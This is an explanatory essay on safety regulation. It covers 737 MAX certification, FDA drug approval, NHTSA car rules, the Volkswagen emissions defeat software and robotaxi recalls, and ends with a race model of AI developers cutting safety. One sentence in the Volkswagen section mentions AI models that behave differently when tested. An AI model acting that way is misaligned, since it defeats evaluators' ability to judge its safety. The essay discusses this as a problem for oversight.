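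The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Its review summary lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor, repeated activations and power over the stabilizer among the problems the FAA addressed. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification. In August 2024 the FAA also updated its general rules on assessing system failures (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024). Five years earlier, the joint review had criticized delays in updating them, which let manufacturers use outdated guidance.

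In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory, so the failure was in production rather than design. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's oversight processes were "not effective".

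By then the FAA had taken back the final airworthiness checks on new MAX aircraft, in 2019, and on Boeing's 787, in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began doing the checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume all the checks, as Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The production limit had risen to 47 a month by then. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

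Alternating weeks let the FAA test Boeing's work independently. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the arrangement and may have been more careful than usual. The trial also covered only the final checks on finished aircraft, whereas the problems with MCAS arose during design. In June 2026, DOT OIG still listed its 2021 recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as unfinished. Four months later, the FAA approved the MAX 10, another variant of the 1967 design. According to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), the approval followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights.

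## How are medicines approved, and what does approval cost?

Drug approval, which Hinton wants to adapt for AI, depends on experiments on people. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft will fail from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can do the same for the human body. Congress responded to disasters by gradually giving the FDA the power to require these experiments.

### From honest labels to proof

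The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels. In 1916 government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. But the act still allowed some dangerous products. In the 1930s a reporter nicknamed an exhibition of them "The American Chamber of Horrors", and every product in it was legal, according to the FDA's history of the period. A bill to replace the act stalled in Congress for five years.

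In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

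The FDA could seize the medicine only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and with other officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility. The company didn't know of the danger because it hadn't looked for one, and no law required it to, so a rule that made firms disclose known hazards would not have helped.

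The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. But if the FDA did not object in time, normally within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), adds that the FDA could not require evidence that a drug worked, and that almost nobody supervised tests on people.

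Thalidomide, a sedative that some pregnant women took for morning sickness, exposed that last gap. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market because the company's safety evidence was too weak. But the company had given more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients and had no legal duty to tell them the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies born to American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy, while FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 American births to the drug.

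Congress responded with the 1962 amendments. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's permission to start human trials and its explicit approval to sell the drug. Trial subjects must give informed consent, and well-controlled studies must show that the drug works. This last requirement, which had little to do with thalidomide, came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and exaggerated advertising.

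The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, citing the strain of rodent the animal tests would have used. They may be right about the animal tests, but Kelsey held the drug back by demanding better data until news of the deformed babies arrived from Europe, and tighter control of experimental use would probably have spared some of the American victims. Waiting worked partly because people in other countries took the drug first, so not every country can protect itself this way at once.

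### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results, manufacturing details and a plan for the human trials. The FDA has 30 days to review the plan and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risks. The FDA's *Step 3*, part of a guide for patients, describes these holds as rare and gives the following figures for the trials.

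| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and plan the larger trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Show whether the drug works and look for less common side effects | About 25–30% |

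At these rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The company then submits a new drug application containing everything it knows about the drug, including data from trials abroad. If the application is complete, the FDA takes six to ten months to decide. The FDA's *Step 4* explains that doctors and statisticians examine the clinical data while a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors also visit trial sites to look for fabricated or missing data. The FDA may consult a committee of outside experts, but a senior official makes the decision. If the drug passes, the agency and the company agree on a label that tells doctors how to use it.

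Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 74% chance that none of them will die from it. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will die. Companies must therefore report serious side effects after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can require further studies, add warnings to the label or remove the drug from the market.

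### Why companies produce the evidence

Suppose an untested drug would earn its maker $500 million. A proper trial would cost $60 million and has a 30% chance of showing that the drug doesn't work, in which case the drug would earn nothing. If doctors cannot tell tested drugs from untested ones, the company expects to make $290 million by running the trial (70% of $500 million, minus the cost) and $500 million by skipping it. A $100 million fine would not change the company's choice, because it would still make $400 million without a trial. But if the FDA can block the sale of untested drugs, the company would earn nothing by skipping the trial, so it runs one.

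A fine would have to exceed $210 million to have the same effect, and the right amount would vary by drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that large technology firms treat fines as a routine budget item, whereas a drug company's whole market depends on approval.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies also have to think about their next application. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a highly profitable company wants the FDA to trust it. They add that the system needs, among other things, a clearly defined product and known ways to measure its risks.

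Drug companies began to produce much more evidence. In 1938 Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to market one of its products. Seidman reports that its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages. These were different drugs, and some of the extra pages may have been worthless, but Parke-Davis probably would not have done all that work voluntarily. Seidman also notes that in Latin America, where the rules were looser, drug companies generally made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards than in the United States. Comparing the two regions is a better guide to what firms do without strict rules than comparing firms that all face the same regulator.

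The FDA can refuse a drug, but it may not see all the evidence, because companies run the trials and hold the data. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*, a review of drugs with very serious side effects, reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about dangers. In another case, lawyers in 2010 found a manufacturer's 1993 report of tissue damage in mice given gadodiamide, a chemical used in medical scans. Lawsuits can therefore uncover evidence that a regulator has missed, as well as compensate victims.

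### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one. Suppose the FDA must decide whether to require another year of trials, and that those trials would certainly reveal any serious danger. The table compares a drug for a deadly disease that has no good treatment with a drug only slightly better than existing ones.

| | Drug for an untreatable disease | Slightly better drug |
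|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per year if the drug is safe | 2,000 | 100 |
| Deaths if it is unsafe and goes on sale now | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance that it is unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths from a year's delay | 1,800 | 90 |
| Expected deaths that the trial prevents | 300 | 300 |
| **Net effect of the trial** | **1,500 more deaths** | **210 fewer deaths** |

The trial of the first drug would save lives overall only if the drug had more than a 40% chance of being dangerous. For the second drug, a chance of just over 3% would be enough. The Covid-19 vaccines resembled the first drug. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic analysis of FDA regulation, concludes that the vaccines' accelerated approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

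The public notices the harm from approving a bad drug more than the harm from delaying a good one. After the 1937 poisonings, a mother wrote to President Roosevelt describing how her child had died in pain, and asked him to stop such sales. When a patient dies while a useful drug is under review, the records usually attribute the death to the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. Kelsey received a medal for holding up thalidomide, but an official who approves a good drug a year early can rarely identify the people who survived because of it. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, finds that when the FDA departs from its expert committees' advice, it is usually more cautious than they were, although the agency may have noticed risks that the committees underrated.

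Delays in approval are easier to notice when patients organise. Disease advocates joined the drug industry in pressing for faster reviews, and in 1992 Congress gave the FDA its first deadlines for deciding on new drugs.

### What the 1962 law cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of delay is in Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with new active ingredients from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

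The decline had started before the law changed. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman therefore built a statistical model of the years 1948 to 1962, based on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model accounted for the earlier fall and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had stayed the same, but the actual number was about 25 fewer.

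The loss of those drugs matters because few new drugs seem to have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing drugs that didn't work, but demand for new drugs was about as strong four years after launch as at the start. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

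The weakest step is the assumption that doctors learn which drugs work. Seidman's own description of the drug market casts doubt on it, because doctors cannot run large controlled experiments and rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them. Steady demand may show only that doctors still believed the advertising.

The model also used only 15 years of data, and would have missed a change in the science itself, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. A comparison with Britain helps to check for such a change. American introductions of new drugs in 1966–71 were 66% below the model's prediction, but they had fallen by only 54% relative to Britain's. Discovery may have slowed in both countries, or, as Peltzman suggests, the American law may also have discouraged British companies, because most new British drugs came from firms with large American sales.

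Even the smaller figure is a large fall, and some of the missing drugs were valuable. A critic of the FDA notes in a Cato Institute article that the agency approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while Britain gained several. The 1962 law probably delayed or prevented useful treatments, although Peltzman's estimate of the overall loss is much less certain.

Peltzman also states in his article that it does not deal with drug safety. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 attack on regulatory delay, nevertheless cites it as finding no measurable improvement in safety. In a longer study, Peltzman did compare the cost of delay with the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

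### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

The 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, charged companies fees to pay for more FDA staff. In return, the agency agreed to decide on applications by fixed deadlines. Since 1997 the deadlines have been six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to unsafe drugs at 56,000 at most. That upper limit assumes the law was responsible for all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, and that those drugs helped nobody.

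But Philipson and colleagues derived the years of life gained from an economic benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion, which they estimated from drug sales and converted at what works out to $100,000 per year of life. If a year of life were worth $300,000, the same benefit would equal only 47,000 to 103,000 years, and the lower figure is less than the possible loss. The upper limit on harm also leaves out drugs that injured people but stayed on the market. Faster review probably did more good than harm, but the margin is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

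Deadlines could also make the FDA rush. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and FDA officials disputed the finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data from a longer period and found that approvals bunched up before deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to need severe warnings or leave the market. They suspected that reviewers had too little time at the end to discuss the risks and decide what to tell doctors.

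Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored other obvious influences on safety. After correcting for both, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The danger of rushing is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is real, deadlines could still be worthwhile because patients get most drugs sooner, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

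### Should the standard depend on the disease?

Drug trials conventionally have to meet a statistical threshold of 2.5%, so a useless drug would pass by luck only once in 40 trials. A stricter threshold lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the threshold that would do the least total harm to patients. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few effective treatments.

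Suppose 10 of every 100 drugs in final trials work, and trials at the usual threshold detect 80% of them. The FDA would then approve eight drugs that work and about two that don't. If it raised the threshold to 25% and kept trials the same size, it would approve nearly all ten drugs that work, but also 22 or 23 that don't.

Someone dying of pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept those odds, since an untested drug may be the only option left. For a disease with a good treatment, useless drugs would do more damage, because patients might take them instead of something that works. The case for varying the standard by disease is strong in principle, but a looser standard would also attract more weak drugs and give companies less reason to run large trials. A looser standard would be safer if the FDA could quickly identify ineffective drugs after approval and remove them.

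### Weak follow-up after approval

The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for drugs that treat some serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, a company can get a drug approved by showing that it improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, and confirm later that patients live longer or feel better. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

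Later trials sometimes fail to confirm a drug's benefit. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) reports that the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial did not show that it extended patients' lives, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 12 years before the FDA withdrew it in 2023, after a trial had found no meaningful benefit.

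Companies are often slow to produce the later evidence. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had committed to after five years. Some of the other 59 may have needed more time, but doctors were prescribing the drugs without the results. Before approval, a company has reason to finish trials quickly because it cannot sell the drug until it does. Approval reverses that incentive, because the company is already selling the drug and a completed trial might take it off the market. The FDA can threaten to withdraw approval, but withdrawing it is harder than refusing it in the first place, because by then patients and doctors rely on the drug.

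In 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency has since moved towards faster approval. In June 2025 it announced a voucher scheme to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. In February 2026 its leaders said that one well-controlled trial with supporting evidence would become the default basis for approval, instead of the traditional two. The vouchers shorten the FDA's review but not the trials. The one-trial policy accepts less evidence before a drug goes on sale, so patients' safety will depend more on the follow-up studies that companies have been slow to finish.

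## How are cars regulated without approval before sale?

A car maker can sell a new model in the United States without approval from a federal safety regulator. The maker certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards.

### Standards, self-certification and recalls

Car makers were slow to add some basic protections voluntarily. According to *1978*, a book chapter on the Ford Pinto, no model had safety door locks until 1955, although doors had been opening in 42% of serious crashes. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused the industry of neglecting safety, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the next year.

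Under the act, NHTSA sets standards for how a vehicle must perform and usually lets the maker decide how to meet them. The fuel-system standard, for example, limits how much fuel may leak after a crash at a given speed, but the maker chooses where to put the tank. The act requires standards to be objective. Self-certification depends on this, because a maker could not know whether it was entitled to certify a car if two laboratories could reach different verdicts on it. NHTSA buys a sample of new cars from dealers and has laboratories test them, and it can fine a maker whose cars fail.

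A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect. A maker that identifies a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars for free. NHTSA also collects complaints from drivers and opens its own investigations. It can order a recall, although the maker can challenge the order in court.

This system gets new models to buyers quickly and spares the regulator from examining each one, but it exposes the public to any defect until someone notices it. That risk is easier to accept for cars than for airliners, because a faulty car usually harms a few people at a time, and a pattern of failures can emerge while most of the cars can still be repaired.

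The European Union requires type approval for cars. A national authority approves a model after a designated laboratory has tested it or watched the maker test it, and the approval is valid in every member state. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building cars to the approved design. Makers can choose where to apply, and they pay the laboratories, which gives both authorities and laboratories a reason to be lenient.

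It is hard to tell which system makes cars safer. Road crashes kill more than twice as many people per head in the United States as in the EU, but Americans drive more, and their roads and traffic laws differ. In 2015 researchers from the University of Michigan and the Swedish research centre SAFER compared cars built to each set of standards. European cars protected people better in front-to-side crashes, and American cars did better in rollovers. These differences probably come more from what each set of standards requires than from who certifies the car.

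### How many lives have safer cars saved?

The best-known estimate of the benefits is NHTSA's own. Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, estimated that improvements to cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts saved more than 330,000 of them, according to *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, a summary by the car-safety charity Global NCAP.

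Kahane started with the people who died in crashes and worked out how many more would have died in cars without the safety technologies. For example, NHTSA estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%. If 55 people died while wearing belts, about 100 would have died without them, so the belts saved about 45 lives. Kahane removed the technologies from the calculation one after another to avoid counting the same life twice. The estimated number of lives saved each year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

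This estimate covers everything the technologies achieved, but cars would have had some of them without regulation. Makers sold lap belts before the 1966 act, and they offered electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, for well over a decade before NHTSA required it in every new car. Belts also save only the people who wear them. The share of Americans who wore them rose from about 14% in the early 1980s to 86% in 2012, largely because states made it compulsory. Much of the credit for the lives belts saved therefore belongs to state laws, which regulated drivers rather than car makers.

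The estimate may also be too low, since it omits improvements that NHTSA never evaluated, and makers may have adopted some features early because they expected a standard. Regulation of car makers has probably saved a great many lives, but nobody can say what share of the 613,501 it accounts for.

### Do safer cars lead to riskier driving?

Kahane's method also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. Peltzman, the economist who estimated the cost of the 1962 drug law, challenged this assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down. Suppose new safety features make a crash 20% less likely to kill someone in the car. If drivers respond by taking more risks and have 25% more crashes, just as many people in cars will die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and drivers will hit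 more pedestrians.

Peltzman fitted a statistical model to road deaths from 1947 to 1965 and used it to predict deaths in the years after the new standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, but actual deaths were about what the model predicted for cars without them. Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out nearly all the benefit. The national data suggested that some occupants had survived, but that more pedestrians had died and more non-fatal accidents had happened as a result.

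Later studies mostly find a much smaller effect than Peltzman did. Peltzman's data ended in 1972, when many cars on the road were older than the standards. Crandall and Graham (1984) used data from a longer period and found that the lives saved inside cars far outnumbered any extra deaths from riskier driving. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws. They found no significant evidence of more careless driving, although belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) did find that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but racing drivers gain far more from taking risks than commuters do.

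Safety standards have therefore probably reduced deaths overall, though by less than calculations that ignore drivers' behaviour suggest. Any extra risk-taking by drivers is particularly unfair to pedestrians, who aren't protected by seat belts or airbags. Harm to pedestrians is also an externality, so car buyers have little reason to pay to prevent it. Yet American standards mainly protect people inside the car. The EU has required new models to pass pedestrian-protection tests since 2005, whereas NHTSA did not propose a comparable standard until 2024.

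### What the Ford Pinto memo was for

In the 1970s, some Ford Pintos caught fire after other cars hit them from behind. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces a calculation from an internal Ford memo that became famous as evidence of corporate callousness.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00m |
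| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06m |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47m |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53m** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.50m** |

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrected the widespread belief that Ford had decided it would be cheaper to pay for Pinto drivers' deaths than to fix the car. The memo dealt with American cars in general, as Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, notes in its summary of the article. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by the whole industry, and the calculation concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end crashes. Ford prepared it to argue against a standard that NHTSA was considering, and used a value per death that came from NHTSA. It estimated costs and benefits to society, so it didn't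 show what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits or why it had designed the Pinto as it did.

The method was also a normal way to judge a proposed rule, and it makes the same comparison of costs and harm that defines cutting corners. The conclusion depended heavily on the value placed on a life. The modification would have been worthwhile if preventing a death was worth more than about $690,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, used a value of $13.7 million for 2024.

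Correcting the story of the memo does not clear Ford. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld punitive damages against the company, citing evidence that crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel system was vulnerable and that Ford could have fixed it cheaply. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, but that its record on fires after rear-end crashes was worse than average.

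The case also exposed gaps in regulation. The fuel-system standard did not cover rear-end crashes until the 1977 model year, so Ford could truthfully certify that earlier Pintos complied. In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to recall the car, citing three deaths and four serious injuries. The center says the petition languished at the agency until 1977. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978.

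### From standards to recalls

Congress created NHTSA mainly to force car makers to adopt better technology by setting standards. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that by the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing new standards and was concentrating on recalls. They attribute the change to the courts and say that Congress and the Reagan administration reinforced it.

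Car makers could challenge a standard in court before it took effect, and NHTSA suffered some damaging defeats. In 1972 a court sent back a rule requiring automatic crash protection, such as airbags, because NHTSA had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective. In 1978 another court struck down parts of a standard for truck brakes. Judges were much more favourable to recalls. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors trucks, the court held that NHTSA could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures. The agency could defend a recall by pointing to parts that had broken, whereas defending a standard meant justifying predictions about technology that might not yet be in production.

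Politics also favoured recalls. Car makers could meet a federal standard by building cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and many 1974 models worked this way. Drivers hated this, and Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it. The same law made car makers pay for recall repairs. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the requirement for automatic crash protection, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not justified doing so.

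Recalls are a poor substitute for standards. They deal with defects in particular models, whereas a standard can raise the safety of every new car. NHTSA generally can't recall a model just because it is riskier to drive than its competitors. By 1980, owners were also bringing in only about half of recalled cars for repair. From 1991 Congress ordered NHTSA to write more standards, but many of these required technology that car makers were already installing.

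### Volkswagen's emissions software

Standards and recalls both depend on information from the carmaker, which may be false. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The cars controlled nitrogen oxide emissions properly during the test but emitted far more on the road. The pollution harmed people who breathed it, while buyers got a car that performed well.

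Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but when California's air regulator tested them again, they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after federal and Californian officials threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models.

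American emissions rules are stricter than the country's safety rules in that a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a model. Both the agency and European authorities approved Volkswagen's diesels without discovering that the company was cheating on emissions, because they relied on standard laboratory tests, often run by the company itself. Self-certification is at least as vulnerable to such cheating. A regulator using either system needs to test products in normal use, without telling the maker when or how. Some researchers see a similar problem with AI models that behave differently under test. The power to refuse approval did help in the end, because Volkswagen needed approval to sell its new cars.

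### Automated driving

Federal standards have never covered how well someone drives, because the states license drivers. The maker of a driverless taxi supplies the automated system that replaces the driver, but no federal standard yet specifies how well that system must drive. Many existing standards also assume that a person is at the controls.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, asked NHTSA to exempt its robotaxi from standards that it could not meet without a steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026 the agency agreed to let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 of them (Gastelu, 2026, *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination*). Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks these controls, met every applicable standard. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The agency says it will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that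 some standards did not apply (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*).

One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and the Cybercab has no brake pedal. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public reply was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA can read the answers, but outside experts can't check them. If Tesla's certification stands, the company will have avoided the wait for an exemption and the limit on vehicle numbers that Zoox accepted, and other carmakers will have less reason to seek exemptions first.

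Although carmakers certify their own vehicles, an exemption from the standards is in effect prior approval. One ground for granting it is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way to exempt automated vehicles. A company can begin with a small service in one area, and NHTSA can relax or tighten the conditions as the technology changes. The agency has also proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from rules that only make sense for human drivers, such as the standard for windscreen wipers.

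**Crash reports.** Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance to NHTSA, which previously often learned of them from the news or the police. It received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, and 787 involving driver assistance. We can't tell from these totals which technology is safer, because companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drove. But the reports help NHTSA decide what to investigate. By July 2026, following up on them had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

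A company that runs its own fleet can carry out a recall by updating the software in every vehicle. It doesn't have to wait for owners to visit a garage, which is one of the main weaknesses of traditional recalls, but the update still has to fix the fault. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, updated its software in November 2025 because its cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after that update, and the agency is now investigating whether it worked. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that school authorities recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations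 since March. That would be consistent with later improvements having solved the problem.

Waymo recalled its robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, there were 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. California, which requires permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In this case, a state's power to withdraw permission stopped the dangerous behaviour even though Waymo still has no permanent fix.

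Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, keeping them off all roads until they could handle every closed lane would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents the American system as a model for regulating new technology because it can support both safety and innovation. The Waymo recalls partly support this view, since regulators could restrict one kind of trip and let the others continue. But the system worked this well partly because the failures were visible and did little harm.

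In March 2026 NHTSA began work on federal performance requirements for automated driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the requirements would govern how the vehicles behave on the road. The 1966 act still requires an objective test, which is easier to write for a fuel tank than for driving. If NHTSA published a fixed list of traffic situations, a company could train its system to handle those without making it safe in others.

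In June the United States voted with China, Japan and European countries for a global regulation that takes a broader approach. It requires makers to manage safety throughout development, monitor their vehicles in use and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A European approval authority can assess the safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. American law has makers certify their own vehicles against objective tests, so NHTSA would have to turn the regulation into such tests or get new powers from Congress to judge safety cases.

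## Are AI developers under pressure to cut corners?

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals a month to catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much this pressure could lead developers to cut corners if the first to build a very powerful AI gained a large advantage.

### The race model

In their model, several teams compete to build the first such AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

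A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. The second team would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it would prefer to losing. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.3, where its rival could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

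The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when µ is 2. At that value, the range of capabilities is twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
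| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. So does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that cutting safety will secure its win, while a team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals may be taking that risk for nothing, because it might have won or lost anyway. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

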